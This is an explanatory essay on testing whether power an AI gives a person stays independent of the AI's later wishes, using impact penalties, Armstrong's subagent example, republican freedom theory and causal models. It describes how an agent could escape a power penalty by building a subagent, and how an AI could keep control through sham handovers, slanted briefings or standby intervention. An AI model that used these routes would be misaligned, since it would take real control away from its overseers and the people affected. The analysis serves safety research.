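# Testing whether power an AI gives to people is independent of what the AI later wants

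## Why handing power to a person needs a test

In AI safety research, power usually means the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. Money, legal authority and computing capacity all confer it. Many researchers expect capable AI systems to gather power whatever their task, since power helps with nearly any task, and some have proposed objectives that penalize a system for gathering it. An AI with such an objective can avoid the penalty by leaving the power with another party, such as a person.

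Suppose an AI manages a city's public fund and gives a resident the legal right to decide whether its money pays for a hospital or a road. The resident may really be in charge, or may just approve whatever the AI turns out to want, in which case the AI still controls the fund. Under the independence test, power belongs to a person only if they would use it in the same way whatever the AI came to want.

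The recipient is the person who gets the power, the handover is the moment they get it, and the use is what they then do with it. The AI's later preferences are what it wants after the handover, which may differ from what it wanted before. The test appears to have no single originator. Its parts come from work on limiting AI side effects, attempts to measure human power, political philosophy about freedom, and the mathematics of cause and effect.

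### Making power costly to the AI

An own-power penalty is a term in an AI's objective that penalizes the AI for increasing its own power. The standard example is attainable utility preservation (AUP), which Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) proposed in *Conservative Agency*. *Conservative Agency* starts from the problem that designers often specify the wrong goal. A factory robot with a slightly wrong goal, for example, might break expensive equipment before anyone can correct it. Since nobody knows the right goal in advance, AUP has the agent preserve its ability to pursue many different goals, in the hope of preserving its ability to pursue the right one. The same penalty also discourages the agent from gaining power, because an agent that suddenly becomes able to achieve many more goals has probably become powerful.

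With a single extra goal, the penalty is

penalty(s, a) = | Q(s, a) − Q(s, ∅) |

Here s is the agent's present situation, a is the action it is considering, and ∅ is doing nothing for one step. Q(s, a) is the attainable utility: the total reward, with later reward counting for less, that the agent could collect if it took action a now and from then on did its best for the extra goal. The vertical bars take the size of the difference and ignore its sign. With several extra goals, the penalties add up. The agent then tries to maximise

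R(s, a) − λ × penalty(s, a) / scale(s)

where R is the reward for its real task, λ is a number that the designers choose to make the penalty stronger or weaker, and scale(s) keeps the penalty comparable from one situation to the next.

Suppose an AI does not yet control the fund, and the extra goal is the road, worth 1 if the city gets it. The AI has a one-in-five chance of getting the city the road by lobbying the council, so its attainable utility stays at 0.2 if it does nothing for a step. Winning the right to sign for the fund would raise that to 1, so the penalty for winning it is 0.8, even if the AI has no interest in roads.

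The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses because an agent can gain ability by disabling its off-switch. An agent can achieve nothing once it is off, so disabling the switch raises its attainable utility for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would let it do so without penalty. Turner and colleagues tested this in five small gridworlds, using randomly generated extra goals. An agent that planned nine steps ahead under the full penalty avoided the unwanted side effect in all five, while the variant that penalised only losses disabled its off-switch. Surprisingly, five random goals were enough to produce cautious behaviour. But the planning agents had perfect models of tiny worlds, and none of those worlds contained anyone the agent could give power to.

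Every Q in the AUP formula is the agent's own. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that AUP protects the agent's own future options. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) object that AUP takes the agent's perspective and does not measure what humans can do.

### Power placed in a second machine

Stuart Armstrong, who had designed impact penalties himself, showed in early 2020 how far an agent can exploit that gap. In his post *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful*, a robot is rewarded when a blue button at the far end of a very long corridor is pressed. Alcoves along the corridor contain teleporters. Once the robot reaches one, it can jump anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designers add the extra goal of standing on a red button that only a teleporting robot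 can reach.

When a robot is k moves from the nearest teleporter, its attainable utility for the red button is Ωγ^(k+1), where Ω is the prize and γ, a number below 1, is the discount for each turn of delay. If Ω is 100 and γ is 0.9, the robot's attainable utility is 72.9 at two moves away and 81 at one move away, so the penalty for moving one step closer is 8.1. So far the penalty works, because if the prize is large enough, the robot zigzags down the corridor and always stays two moves from a teleporter.

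The robot can avoid the penalty if it has enough spare parts beside it to build a second robot, a subagent. During construction, the builder is still two moves from a teleporter, and its fastest route to the red button is still to walk to the teleporter itself, so its attainable utility does not change and it incurs no penalty. It then switches the subagent on and does nothing forever, so the formula compares doing nothing with doing nothing and returns zero every turn. The subagent walks into an alcove, teleports to the blue button and presses it, and the builder gets its reward because any robot's press counts. The plan is worthwhile as long as the walk would have taken at least three turns longer than the building.

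Switching the subagent on could change the builder's attainable utility, since a powerful robot could help or hinder the builder in reaching the red button. In Armstrong's longer treatment, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, the builder programs the subagent to stand still for two turns and then act freely. This wait keeps the builder's attainable utility unchanged at the moment of calculation. More generally, the builder can make a subagent that would help or obstruct the builder just enough to keep that utility constant if the builder ever pursued the extra goal, but that acts freely once the builder clearly isn't pursuing it. This works because the penalty is calculated by supposing that the builder switches to the extra goal, and the subagent can act differently depending on whether the builder does.

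The escape has limits. If the formula compares the present with a world in which the agent had never acted, the subagent keeps some restrictions, so it may go near the red button but not press it. An agent also can't use a subagent to avoid the penalty for losing ability. For example, a robot that gives its only legs to an independent subagent is still penalized for losing them.

The escape also requires the builder to give up command of the subagent. If the subagent obeyed a shout of "go south", shouting would be the builder's quickest way to the red button, and the subagent's abilities would count toward the builder's own score. This condition matters for gifts to people because power escapes the penalty when the builder cannot command whoever holds it, but the holder will do what the builder wants anyway.

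In a comment on Armstrong's post, Alex Turner, AUP's first author, called this problem the main open challenge left in impact measurement. Armstrong's robot had become far better at getting the blue button pressed while its measured ability to reach the red one stayed the same. In late February 2020, Turner proposed changing the extra goal to the agent's real task, and penalizing only increases in the agent's ability to achieve it. The agent could then no longer get better at its task while the measurement stayed the same, because that ability was what was being measured. A subagent that held the measurement down would also hold down the ability the agent had built it to increase, so the agent seemed to have no reason to build it.

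Armstrong found a way round this version too. Suppose that building the subagent takes N turns and is close to the best way of doing the task. The builder programs the subagent to hold the builder back for one turn before pursuing the task if it is finished on time, and to pursue the task at once if it is finished a turn late. Continuing to build and pausing now have the same expected value, because either way one turn is lost, so continuing incurs no penalty. After that the builder idles, as before. Turner largely accepted the diagnosis that an agent able to restrict its own future actions can change the quantity the penalty measures. His reply fixes the mismatch between the measured goal and the real one, but it keeps the comparison with doing nothing, which fails to count a finished subagent.

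### A person in place of the subagent

Including the subagent's power in the penalty would require defining a subagent in advance, and Armstrong doubted that anyone could. A boulder rolling down the corridor might do the same job as a subagent, and "suppose the boulder decided to turn south" has no clear meaning. A commenter on the longer post considered a blunter fix, dropping the comparison with doing nothing, but concluded that the AI would then have a reason to stop humans from becoming good at the extra goal. The commenter added that the penalty doesn't distinguish between humans and subagents.

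The supposition makes sense for a person, though not for the boulder, because the recipient of the fund has values and could have decided otherwise. This makes a test possible, but a person may also agree with the AI for reasons of their own, a complication that doesn't arise with Armstrong's robots.

AUP handles the exchange poorly, as the fund example shows. In this example, the AI holds the right to spend the fund, and there are two extra goals, the hospital and the road, each worth 1 to an agent that can secure it. The figures are illustrative and ignore delay and scaling.

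| The AI's action | Hospital: attainable utility for the AI | Road: attainable utility for the AI | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing and keeps the right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives it to a recipient who follows the AI's wishes | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives it to a recipient who will build the hospital regardless | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The original version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes an AI for really giving up power but not for a sham handover. Turner's revised version penalizes only increases in what the AI can do, and since neither kind of handover causes one, it penalizes neither. Turner and colleagues designed AUP to prevent side effects, however, and never proposed it as a way of verifying that an AI has really handed over power.

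A recipient can end up in the middle row without being weak or corrupt. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) models an AI that can only talk. In each round, the person follows the AI's message with probability ε and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Messages that flatter the person or build dependence raise ε, and disuse lowers it. Oberman's example is a driver who stops checking the directions because they are usually right, and a year later could not find the way alone. Small details can determine whether an AI rewarded for approval cultivates such reliance. In one worked example, the AI's best policy does so when sessions last sixteen rounds but not when they last fifteen.

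Oberman measures a person's power by what they can guarantee no matter what the AI says. The idea comes from the political theory of domination, where domination means being subject to someone else's unchecked ability to interfere. This is the closest formal measure to the independence test, but it considers the worst messages the AI could send, whereas the independence test concerns the difference that a change in the AI's preferences would make. Oberman also leaves out changes in what the person wants. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) addresses these with the example of someone whose conversation with an assistant puts unnoticed pressure on them to rank economic needs above environmental protection, or the reverse. In the paper's extreme case, people who judge and act on values that are not authentically theirs become "substrates" through which AI lives.

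One could also measure the recipient's power directly. For each of many possible goals, Heitzig and Potham model how a person with that goal would behave and calculate how likely they are to attain it. They then combine the results on a logarithmic scale. Leaving delay aside, a recipient who would get the hospital if they wanted it and the road if they wanted that has log₂ 2, or one bit, of power over the fund. A recipient who would sign for the AI's road in either case has log₂ 1, or zero bits. A full account needs both this calculation, which varies the person's goals while keeping the AI's behaviour fixed, and the independence test, which varies what the AI wants while keeping the person's values fixed.

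### Preferences, counterfactuals and interventions

Here, "the AI prefers the road" means that it would choose the road if it could bring about either option, whether or not it has feelings. The AI's preferences can change. For example, it may have no preference at the handover but come to prefer the road when new traffic figures arrive in the spring.

The independence test depends on a counterfactual, which is what the recipient would have done if the AI had come to want something else. Suppose the AI came to prefer the road and the recipient built the road. The test requires that the recipient would have built it even if the AI had come to prefer the hospital. No record of the decision can settle this, because a record covers only what happened, and the AI preferred the road.

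A causal model supplies the missing history. It lists variables and gives a rule for how each one's value depends on others. For the fund, the variables might be the traffic figures, the AI's later preference, the AI's advice, the recipient's values and the use of the fund. The traffic figures affect the AI's preference, which affects its advice. The use of the fund depends on the recipient's values and the traffic figures, and the test has to determine whether it also depends on the advice.

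An intervention sets one variable from outside and leaves the other rules alone. If W stands for the AI's later preference, do(W = hospital) means making the AI prefer the hospital, whatever the traffic figures would have led it to prefer. Suppose ten successive recipients each built what the AI preferred at the time. They may have been obeying the AI, or they may have read the same traffic figures and drawn the same conclusion. Observing that the AI prefers the hospital is evidence that traffic is light, but setting that preference from outside neither changes the traffic nor gives evidence about it. Under do(W = hospital), when traffic is heavy, a recipient who was following the figures still builds the road, while one who was following the AI switches to the hospital.

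*Stop button*, a proposal about when an AI should let people turn it off, describes how to compute this by running the AI's own model of the world forward while repeatedly resetting one variable to the chosen value. In the proposal, that variable is whether a human wants to press the button. The method requires a model modular enough to contain a variable that corresponds to the wish in question. The same requirement applies to the fund, and an AI's preferences may not be located in one identifiable place.

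The test must also specify which other variables stay fixed because, as *Counterfactual control incentives* points out, a counterfactual has no definite meaning until that is decided. The independence test fixes the handover, the recipient, the recipient's values at the handover and the traffic figures. A weakness of fixing the recipient is that an AI that had picked a like-minded resident beforehand would pass. The AI's advice, however, must be free to change with its preference. If the advice were fixed too, even a recipient who always follows it would build the same thing every time, because the AI's new preference would never reach them.

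## Power that lasts only while someone else allows it

The philosophical idea closest to the independence test is an old view about slavery. A slave whose kindly master never interferes may live much as a free person does, but nothing prevents the master from starting to interfere. Writers in the republican tradition, which goes back to ancient Rome and is unrelated to the American party, hold that such a slave is unfree because everything the slave does depends on the master's continuing goodwill. A recipient whose use of the fund would change as soon as the AI's wishes changed is in a similar position.

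### Freedom as the absence of a master

Frank Lovett and Philip Pettit are two of the philosophers who revived this view. In *Preserving Republican Freedom* (2019), they count a person A as free to choose whether to do something to the extent that no other agent B has "the uncontrolled ability to interfere voluntarily in A's choice". Interference includes force, penalties, threats and deception about the options. B's ability is uncontrolled if nothing reliably restrains B. Republicans disagree about whether A must restrain B or whether laws and allies can do so, but they largely agree that the protection must survive a change in what A prefers and, more importantly, a change in what B would prefer A to choose. B therefore dominates A if nothing reliably restrains B, even if B is benevolent and very unlikely to interfere.

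Domination can be milder than slavery. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) describes an employer who can fire workers for speaking out about the government but lets them say what they like at election time. A worker who speaks freely then does so because the employer allows it. Pettit says the worker has latitude but not liberty. This case is closer to the fund than the slave's is, because the employer's power covers one kind of choice and neither party has to behave badly.

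Someone can also interfere with a person without dominating them. Thomas Simpson, a critic of the view, gives an example in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Someone who wants to drink less gives a friend the key to the alcohol cabinet and tells the friend to return it only with a day's notice. If the friend refuses to hand it over the same night, that is interference on the owner's terms. It would be domination if the friend kept the key out of spite, or even for the owner's own good. Similarly, a resident could tell the AI to delay every payment by a day and still control the fund, as long as the AI would follow the instruction whatever it later wanted.

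### Preference that decides the outcome

The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of doctors who withhold a treatment from an unconscious patient because the patient objected to it, although they think this lowers the chance of recovery. The patient makes no choice at the time, but the patient's preference determines what happens, and Sen counts this as a form of liberty. Pettit (2001), in *Capability and Freedom*, calls it decisive preference. It requires that the outcome come about because the person prefers it, rather than by luck.

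Pettit argues that a decisive preference must meet two conditions. First, it must be decisive whatever its content, so that the person would get A if they preferred A and B if they preferred B. Otherwise a prisoner could become free just by learning to like prison. Sen explicitly accepts this condition. Second, its decisiveness must not depend on anyone's favour. Some people can have either A or B, but only while they stay on good terms with someone powerful. If that were enough for freedom, people could free themselves by learning to flatter their masters, or by losing their distaste for hiding things from them.

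The condition about content resembles the own-values test, which checks whether the recipient would use the power differently if their own values were different. The condition about favour resembles the independence test. A resident who would get whichever they wanted, the hospital or the road, meets the condition about content. If they would get it only because the AI objects to neither, they still meet that condition but fail the condition about favour.

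People whose preferences are decisive can also stay in charge while others do the work. On Pettit's account, they can control an arrangement through their preferences without directing it, as long as they accept it only because it gives them what they prefer and would have it changed if it stopped doing so. A resident could therefore leave routine payments to the AI and still keep the power, if they would notice when the payments went wrong and could make a lasting correction.

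### The argument applied to the fund

Suppose that the resident has the right to sign for the fund, but works from briefings that the AI writes. The AI is content with either project. The republican argument that the AI nevertheless keeps control of the fund runs as follows:

1. The AI could redirect the resident's use of the fund.
2. It does not want to do so now.
3. What it wants may change.
4. So the resident decides only by the AI's leave.

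Whether the AI could redirect the resident depends partly on what counts as redirecting. Pettit counts removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. A false traffic forecast would therefore count, but an accurate one would not, even though it might also change the resident's mind. Some influence of that kind is harmless. The premise also assumes that nobody would stop the AI. If an auditor would catch every false briefing before the resident signed, the AI could try to redirect the fund this way but would fail.

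An AI can dominate a resident who passes the independence test. A resident too stubborn to give in to any threat would pass, because they would build the same thing whatever the AI wanted, but an AI with an unchecked ability to punish them would still dominate them. A resident can also fail the test without being dominated. Pettit holds that an agent can't dominate anyone without knowing of its own power. If a resident tries to guess the AI's wishes and obey them, and the AI has no idea that this is happening, then on Pettit's account the AI does not dominate the resident. The resident still fails the test, because their use of the fund follows the AI's preferences.

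The second premise, that the AI is content at present, explains why nobody sees any interference. The AI may be content because it has no view about the projects, or because it favours the road but cares more about leaving the decision to the resident. For a republican, this deference is just another preference that could change, like the master's kindness, even if it looks like a safeguard. A test that made the AI prefer the other project but left its deference alone would find no effect and pass the resident too easily. The test has to change the AI's preferences enough that it would bring about the other project if it could.

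An AI whose wants could never change would undermine the third premise. According to Simpson, Pettit's theory allows an internal check to prevent domination if it disables the agent, as a phobia does, but a moral conviction is not enough, because the agent could abandon it. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) considers whether an AI with built-in limits on its desires would still be an agent, and points out that a decent person may be unable to form a desire to torture a child for fun, yet is no less an agent for that. So the idea of an AI with unchangeable wants may be coherent, but an AI that its developer can retrain is not one, however settled its preferences seem.

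If the premises hold and nobody else can stop the AI, the conclusion follows, but that doesn't mean the resident is worse off. Luck examines a similar argument, that a friendly superintelligent AI would dominate humanity and that people should therefore not want one to exist, and puts God in the AI's place. A perfectly good God would have at least as much uncontrolled power over human choices, so anyone who would like God to exist has to reject one of the argument's premises. This is a fair challenge to the claim that domination is always bad, but it doesn't support the claim that the AI has given its power away. The AI would still control the fund even if the resident were glad to have a good AI in the background.

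### Control that nobody exercises

In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) distinguishes active control from standby control. The philosopher Isaiah Berlin compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of them at will. Even if every door stays open, the person can walk through one only because the doorkeeper allows it, so the doorkeeper has standby control.

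Harry Frankfurt made a similar figure famous in a debate about moral responsibility. Many philosophers had accepted that a person is responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) illustrates the principle's appeal with a man who steals a colleague's lunch because a bully forces him to. Blaming him seems wrong, apparently because he had no alternative.

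Frankfurt (1969) offers a counterexample in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*. Black wants Jones to perform a certain action, but would rather not reveal this. He can predict what Jones is about to decide, perhaps because Jones's face always twitches before one of the two decisions. If Jones is about to decide against the action, Black will use a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of the brain to make him perform it. But Jones decides on the action for his own reasons, so Black does nothing.

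An AI could have the same relationship to the resident. Suppose it watches for clues about what the resident is about to sign and has a briefing ready that would certainly change their mind.

| The AI prefers | The resident is inclined towards | What the AI does | What the city gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | Hospital | Nothing | Hospital |
| Hospital | Road | Steps in | Hospital |
| Road | Hospital | Steps in | Road |
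| Road | Road | Nothing | Road |

Suppose the AI and the resident both prefer the hospital, and the resident signs for it. The resident has made up their own mind, and nobody has interfered. But if the AI had come to prefer the road, it would have stepped in and the city would have got the road, so the resident's power fails the independence test. In all four cases the city gets what the AI prefers.

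Frankfurt would still hold the resident responsible for the hospital. Jones could not have done otherwise, but that fact played no part in why he acted, and he would have done the same if Black had never existed. Frankfurt reaches this point through cases of coercion. Suppose someone has already decided to do something, and then someone else makes an irresistible threat to force them to do it. If they act for their original reasons and not because of the threat, they are as responsible as if nobody had threatened them. On this view, responsibility depends on what actually produced the action, whereas standby control depends on what would have happened if the two parties had disagreed. The resident can therefore deserve the blame for a badly chosen hospital without ever having had the power to build the road.

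Philosophers still dispute the counterexample. *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes one objection, that Jones keeps a "flicker" of freedom because he could at least have shown the sign that triggers Black. The reply is that a sign such as a twitch is not a decision and has no moral significance. It would also be no use to the resident, who could set off the AI's intervention but could not get the road. *Frankfurt Enablers and Frankfurt Disablers* raises a deeper difficulty by imagining a standby helper who would enable a person to act if the need arose. If the helper's presence can affect what the person is capable of, Black's presence may do so too, and we can't assume that Jones keeps the capacities that responsibility requires. *Frankfurt-style cases User Manual* answers that one form of Frankfurt's argument survives even if this is true.

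In *Actions, Thought-Experiments and the ‘Principle of Alternate Possibilities’*, Maria Alvarez rejects the examples altogether. She argues that nothing could cause a person to perform an action they cannot avoid, because such an event would not be their action. If she is right, a resident under the AI's complete control would not really be signing for anything. The money would still go where the AI wanted, so the independence test does not need a settled theory of responsibility.

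### Whether anyone can escape domination

Simpson argues that republican freedom is impossible. In one example, a slave has three benevolent masters, none of them strong enough to interfere alone, though any two could do it together. Simpson says that they still dominate the slave, who has good reason to please them and whose only protection is their goodwill. By the same reasoning, everyone is unfree, because everyone lives among people who could overpower them by joining forces. Republicans can't easily deny that unorganized groups have such power, since their own theory holds that the state doesn't dominate its citizens partly because the citizens could rise together against it.

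Simpson uses two procedures that resemble an intervention on an AI's preferences. The first, the Can Do test, comes from the philosopher Niko Kolodny. Under this test, B has the power to interfere with A if B would succeed upon wanting to, with everyone else's will unchanged. None of the benevolent masters would succeed alone, so Simpson adds a Can Do Together test, under which a group has this power if its members would succeed when they all wanted to interfere by joint action. The masters have the power under this second test.

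Lovett and Pettit reply that wanting to act together does not by itself make people able to. They imagine a woman who jogs through a park each evening, past the homes of many people, any two of whom could attack her. Two neighbours who both secretly wished to do so would still need to know of each other's wish and have an obvious way to act on it, such as a time and place to meet. In a healthy society, even sounding out a neighbour would be risky. By contrast, if the customers of a café in the segregated American South all knew that the others would help to throw out a Black visitor, they dominated that visitor whether or not anyone moved. Pettit later distinguished the possibility that an existing agent will interfere with you from the possibility that such an agent will come to exist. He counts only the first as domination.

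The reply works well for the jogger but less well for the three masters. Lovett and Pettit admit that a slave might reasonably fear masters who could easily reach an understanding, but they deny that such masters dominate the slave before they reach it. They attribute the fear to the likelihood that the masters will acquire the ability. Their reply therefore depends heavily on the difference between having an ability and being about to acquire it. *Freedom and Trust* (2019) is a rejoinder to their paper.

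An AI that already writes the resident's briefings needs no accomplice, so it has the kind of power that Lovett and Pettit recognize. The difference between present and future abilities also matters less under the independence test, because the test concerns what the resident will eventually do. If the decision is a month away and the AI would learn to sway the resident within a week of wanting to, the resident fails the test.

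However, Simpson's example reveals a gap. Suppose the resident consults two AIs, both of which favour the hospital, and would switch to the road only if both recommended it. Changing either AI's preference alone makes no difference, so the resident passes the test for each one. But the two AIs together could redirect the fund, and detecting this requires changing both preferences at once.

### Improbable changes of mind

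Another objection is that a very unlikely change of preference should hardly matter. Carter and Shnayderman (2018), in *The Impossibility of “Freedom as Independence”*, imagine a man whose wife could easily stab him with a kitchen knife as he falls asleep. Whether he finishes his nap depends on her will, just as a slave's life depends on the master's. If the mere possibility of interference removes freedom, they argue, nobody is free to do anything. The theory they directly criticize counts every such possibility as a loss of freedom, and they allow that republicans can answer that the wife could not kill him with impunity. That answer helps the resident only if the prospect of punishment, or some other check, would actually restrain the AI.

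Carter and Shnayderman prefer a liberal account, which weights each possible interference by its probability. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the AI will come to oppose the resident's choice, and a 90 percent chance that it would then get its way. The overall risk is 0.9 percent. Making disagreement ten times rarer would reduce the risk to 0.09 percent, while cutting the AI's chance of success to 10 percent would reduce it to 0.1 percent. On the liberal account, the two measures are almost equally good. A republican would see a large difference, because if disagreement were only made rarer, the AI would still win nine disagreements out of ten.

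Lovett and Pettit deny that their view ignores probability. No protection is perfect, so they want non-interference to be as probable as possible in each scenario, however unlikely the scenario is. In the example, that means lowering the 90 percent. They also use ordinary probabilities for powers that an agent does not yet have. Carter and Shnayderman, following Matthew Kramer, object that nobody can rule out that a person will acquire dangerous powers, so in practice the two concerns nearly always converge.

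Some republicans accept the awkward consequences of their view. The philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general who kept a battery of nuclear missiles in working order as a hobby and never thought of firing them. Gaus found it absurd to say that people who had never heard of this man became freer when he gave up the missiles. *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats* replies that the general did make these people less free, because he already had the missiles and no institution controlled him. The paper treats such a case as a sign of a gap in a society's protections.

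The independence test is on the republican side of this dispute. Setting the AI's preference to the road shows what would follow from that preference, not how likely it is. Such a measure is useful in practice because the 1 percent in the example is an estimate of what the AI will want in future, and overseers who could make that estimate with confidence would have much less need to test the handover. The probability still matters when a city decides how much to spend on an auditor.

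### Subordination instead of domination

Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, argues that the republican complaint about domination is an unstable mixture of a concern with being safe from invasion and a concern with social hierarchy. Kolodny's own theory treats hierarchy separately, as subordination. A person may be subordinate to someone who has power over them, but also to someone who only has more power over third parties or enjoys more unearned regard.

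*Relations of Inferiority and Structural Domination* (Icardi, 2025) defends republicanism using Dorothea Gädeke's version, in which a power to interfere counts as domination only if it rests on a lasting, structural inequality. This would deal with the case of the jogger and her neighbours. Kolodny answers that Gädeke's theory is really about hierarchy. One of her examples is a taxi driver who drives past a Black customer and picks up a white one. Kolodny says that the driver has not interfered with anyone's choice, but that white people in that society have more power than Black people.

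The choice between the theories matters in practice for the fund. Pettit points out that subordination, as Kolodny describes it, exists only if the people involved register the inequality in some way. A resident unaware that the AI could redirect them might therefore escape subordination, but not domination, and would still fail the independence test. Kolodny also holds that only natural individuals can be one another's superiors or inferiors, so no resident could be subordinate to an AI.

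If the resident complained of being subordinated, the complaint would have to be about other people, such as executives who can retrain the AI and so decide what the city builds. The independence test gives the same result whether the AI's new preference comes from those executives or from new traffic figures, so it can't show whether the resident is under the executives' power. Testing that would require varying what the executives want and checking whether the city's project changes with it.

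## How to state the independence test exactly

An AI's preferences only count as later preferences relative to a handover, so an exact statement of the test has to put events in order. For the fund, the order is:

1. The AI chooses the recipient.
2. The handover gives the recipient the right to spend the fund.
3. The AI comes to have a later preference, W, for the hospital or the road.
4. The AI acts on W, for example in the briefings it writes.
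5. The recipient signs for a project. This is the use, H.
6. The city gets a hospital or a road.

A rule determines each step's result from the earlier steps and a background state, ε. ε covers everything the steps leave out, such as the traffic figures and the recipient's values at the handover and mood on the day. Given ε, the rules determine everything else. The intervention do(W = road) replaces only the rule for step 3, so it can change steps 4 to 6 but not steps 1 and 2. H_w(ε) is the use that results in background state ε when an intervention sets the AI's later preference to w.

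Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, use a similar timeline to study whether people can switch an AI off. The AI acts, the human decides whether to request a shutdown, the AI acts again, and the system either shuts down or keeps running. They include the first action because the AI could already use it to get the outcome it wants. For the same reason, we need to intervene before step 1 to detect an AI that gets the outcome it wants by choosing a recipient who shares its goals.

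### Three forms of the test

In the strict form, the use must be the same in every background state, whatever the AI comes to want:

H_w(ε) = H_w′(ε) for every ε and every pair of preferences w and w′

In the average form, only the probabilities must match:

P(H = h | do(W = w)) = P(H = h | do(W = w′)) for every use h and every pair w and w′

These probabilities come from averaging over the background states. The graded form allows the two sides to differ by up to a stated bound.

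All three adapt existing ideas about causation to handovers of power. The average form is what *Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) calls causal independence. The strict form is a weaker version of causal irrelevance, which *Agent Incentives* (2021) takes from Galles and Pearl. Causal irrelevance also requires the use to stay the same when further interventions set other variables to any values.

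The strict form and causal irrelevance can give different results when an auditor checks the AI's work. Suppose an AI that wanted the road would send the resident a slanted briefing, and an auditor would always correct it before the resident signed. The resident would then build the same thing whatever the AI wanted, so the case passes the strict form. It fails causal irrelevance, because a second intervention that stopped the auditor from correcting anything would let the slanted briefing through and change what the resident builds. The strict form is the weaker requirement, and it suits the fund better because a reliable auditor is a real protection. It also covers the case where the AI could get rid of the auditor, since an AI that wanted the road would do so at step 4.

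If the diagram of the causal model shows no chain of causes from W to H, the strict form holds whatever the rules are. A city that cut off every route by which the AI could affect the resident after the handover could therefore claim a pass without knowing anything about the resident's psychology. A diagram that does show a chain isn't enough to establish a failure. Ay and Polani prove that some set of rules would then make how the power is used depend on the AI's preference, but the actual rules may not.

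The strict and average forms can give different results for the same person. *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (Tschantz, Datta and colleagues, 2014) illustrates the underlying problem with a drug trial on mice. A mouse may live with or without the drug, die with or without it, die only if treated, or live only if treated. A scientist sees each mouse either with the drug or without it, and so can't tell which type it is. A resident may likewise build the hospital regardless of what the AI wants, build the road regardless, follow the AI, or oppose it.

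A resident might follow the AI on half of all days and oppose it on the other half. The probability of a hospital is then 0.5 whatever the AI wants, so the resident passes the average form. They fail the strict form completely, because the AI's preference determines what gets built every day. But the AI can't use this influence unless it knows which kind of day it is. If it knew, it would recommend the opposite of what it wanted on days when the resident opposes it, and the resident would fail the average form too. The average form shows whether an AI that wants the road makes the road more likely, while the strict form also counts influence that the AI can't use to get what it wants.

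### Measuring how far the use depends on the AI

Few real recipients would meet either exact standard, so the graded form matters most in practice. Suppose the resident builds the hospital with probability 0.8 under do(W = hospital) and 0.6 under do(W = road). The gap is 0.2, so the resident fails if the city's bound is 0.1 and passes if it is 0.25.

The gap does not reveal how often the AI's preference matters. Two quite different residents could produce the same figures:

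| How the resident responds | Share of background states, first resident | Share of background states, second resident |
|---|---|---|
| Builds the hospital either way | 60% | 40% |
| Builds the road either way | 20% | 0% |
| Follows the AI | 20% | 40% |
| Opposes the AI | 0% | 20% |

Both residents build the hospital 80 percent of the time under do(W = hospital) and 60 percent of the time under do(W = road). But the AI's preference changes what the first resident does in 20 percent of background states and what the second does in 60 percent, which are the lowest and highest shares consistent with those rates. If nobody ever opposes the AI just because of what it wants, the share equals the difference between the two rates.

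The city could not tell the two residents apart by setting the AI's preference from outside, however often it did so. Carey (2024), in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models*, illustrates this with two models of a lawn and a sprinkler. In one, some grass does better without the sprinkler, while in the other, some grass thrives or dies regardless of the sprinkler. Two such models can predict the same results for every intervention but imply different things about what would have happened to the same patch of grass. Questions about what would have happened compare two situations, only one of which can occur, and critics object that answering them requires assumptions no experiment could check. Researchers can still often calculate bounds on the answer, such as the 20 and 60 percent here.

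The second measure treats the AI's preference as a signal and asks how much of it gets through to the recipient's use. Ay and Polani call this quantity information flow and measure it in bits. For the fund, it is

flow = Σ_w p(w) Σ_h P(h | do(w)) × log₂ [ P(h | do(w)) / P̄(h) ]

Here p(w) is the weight given to each preference, and P̄(h) is the overall probability of use h when the preferences have those weights. With each preference weighted at one half, the overall probability of the hospital is 0.7 and that of the road is 0.3. The calculation is then:

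- For do(W = hospital): 0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.7) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.3) = 0.0371
- For do(W = road): 0.6 × log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4/0.3) = 0.0326
- Flow: ½ × 0.0371 + ½ × 0.0326 = 0.035 bits

A resident who always followed the AI would carry one bit, and one who ignored it would carry none. A flow of 0.035 bits and a gap of 0.2 describe the same resident, though the flow sounds much smaller. For small gaps, the flow shrinks roughly with the square of the gap. If the probabilities were 0.75 and 0.65, the gap would halve to 0.1 and the flow would fall to about a quarter, or 0.009 bits. A city that set its bound in bits could easily accept more dependence than it meant to.

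The flow also depends on the weights. Ay and Polani's formula weights each of the sender's states by its actual probability. If the AI had a 99 percent chance of preferring the hospital, the flow would drop from 0.035 bits to about 0.0015, although the resident would respond to the AI exactly as before. Even if the resident obeyed the AI completely, the flow would be only 0.08 bits. Using the actual probabilities would therefore bring back the liberal view that an unlikely change of mind hardly matters. Equal weights avoid this, and so does the gap, which has no weights.

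Researchers disagree about how to measure causal strength. *Quantifying causal influences* (2012) lists several conditions for a good measure and argues that both information flow and average causal effect, which is closely related to the gap, violate them even in networks of three variables or fewer. It proposes a different measure, based on how much the overall probabilities change when interventions corrupt the causal links. But for one preference and one decision, the gap is easy to interpret, and it also shows how small effects add up. If the resident makes fifty such decisions a year, a gap of 0.2 in each means that a change in the AI's preference would change ten of them on average.

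### Why observed preferences are not enough

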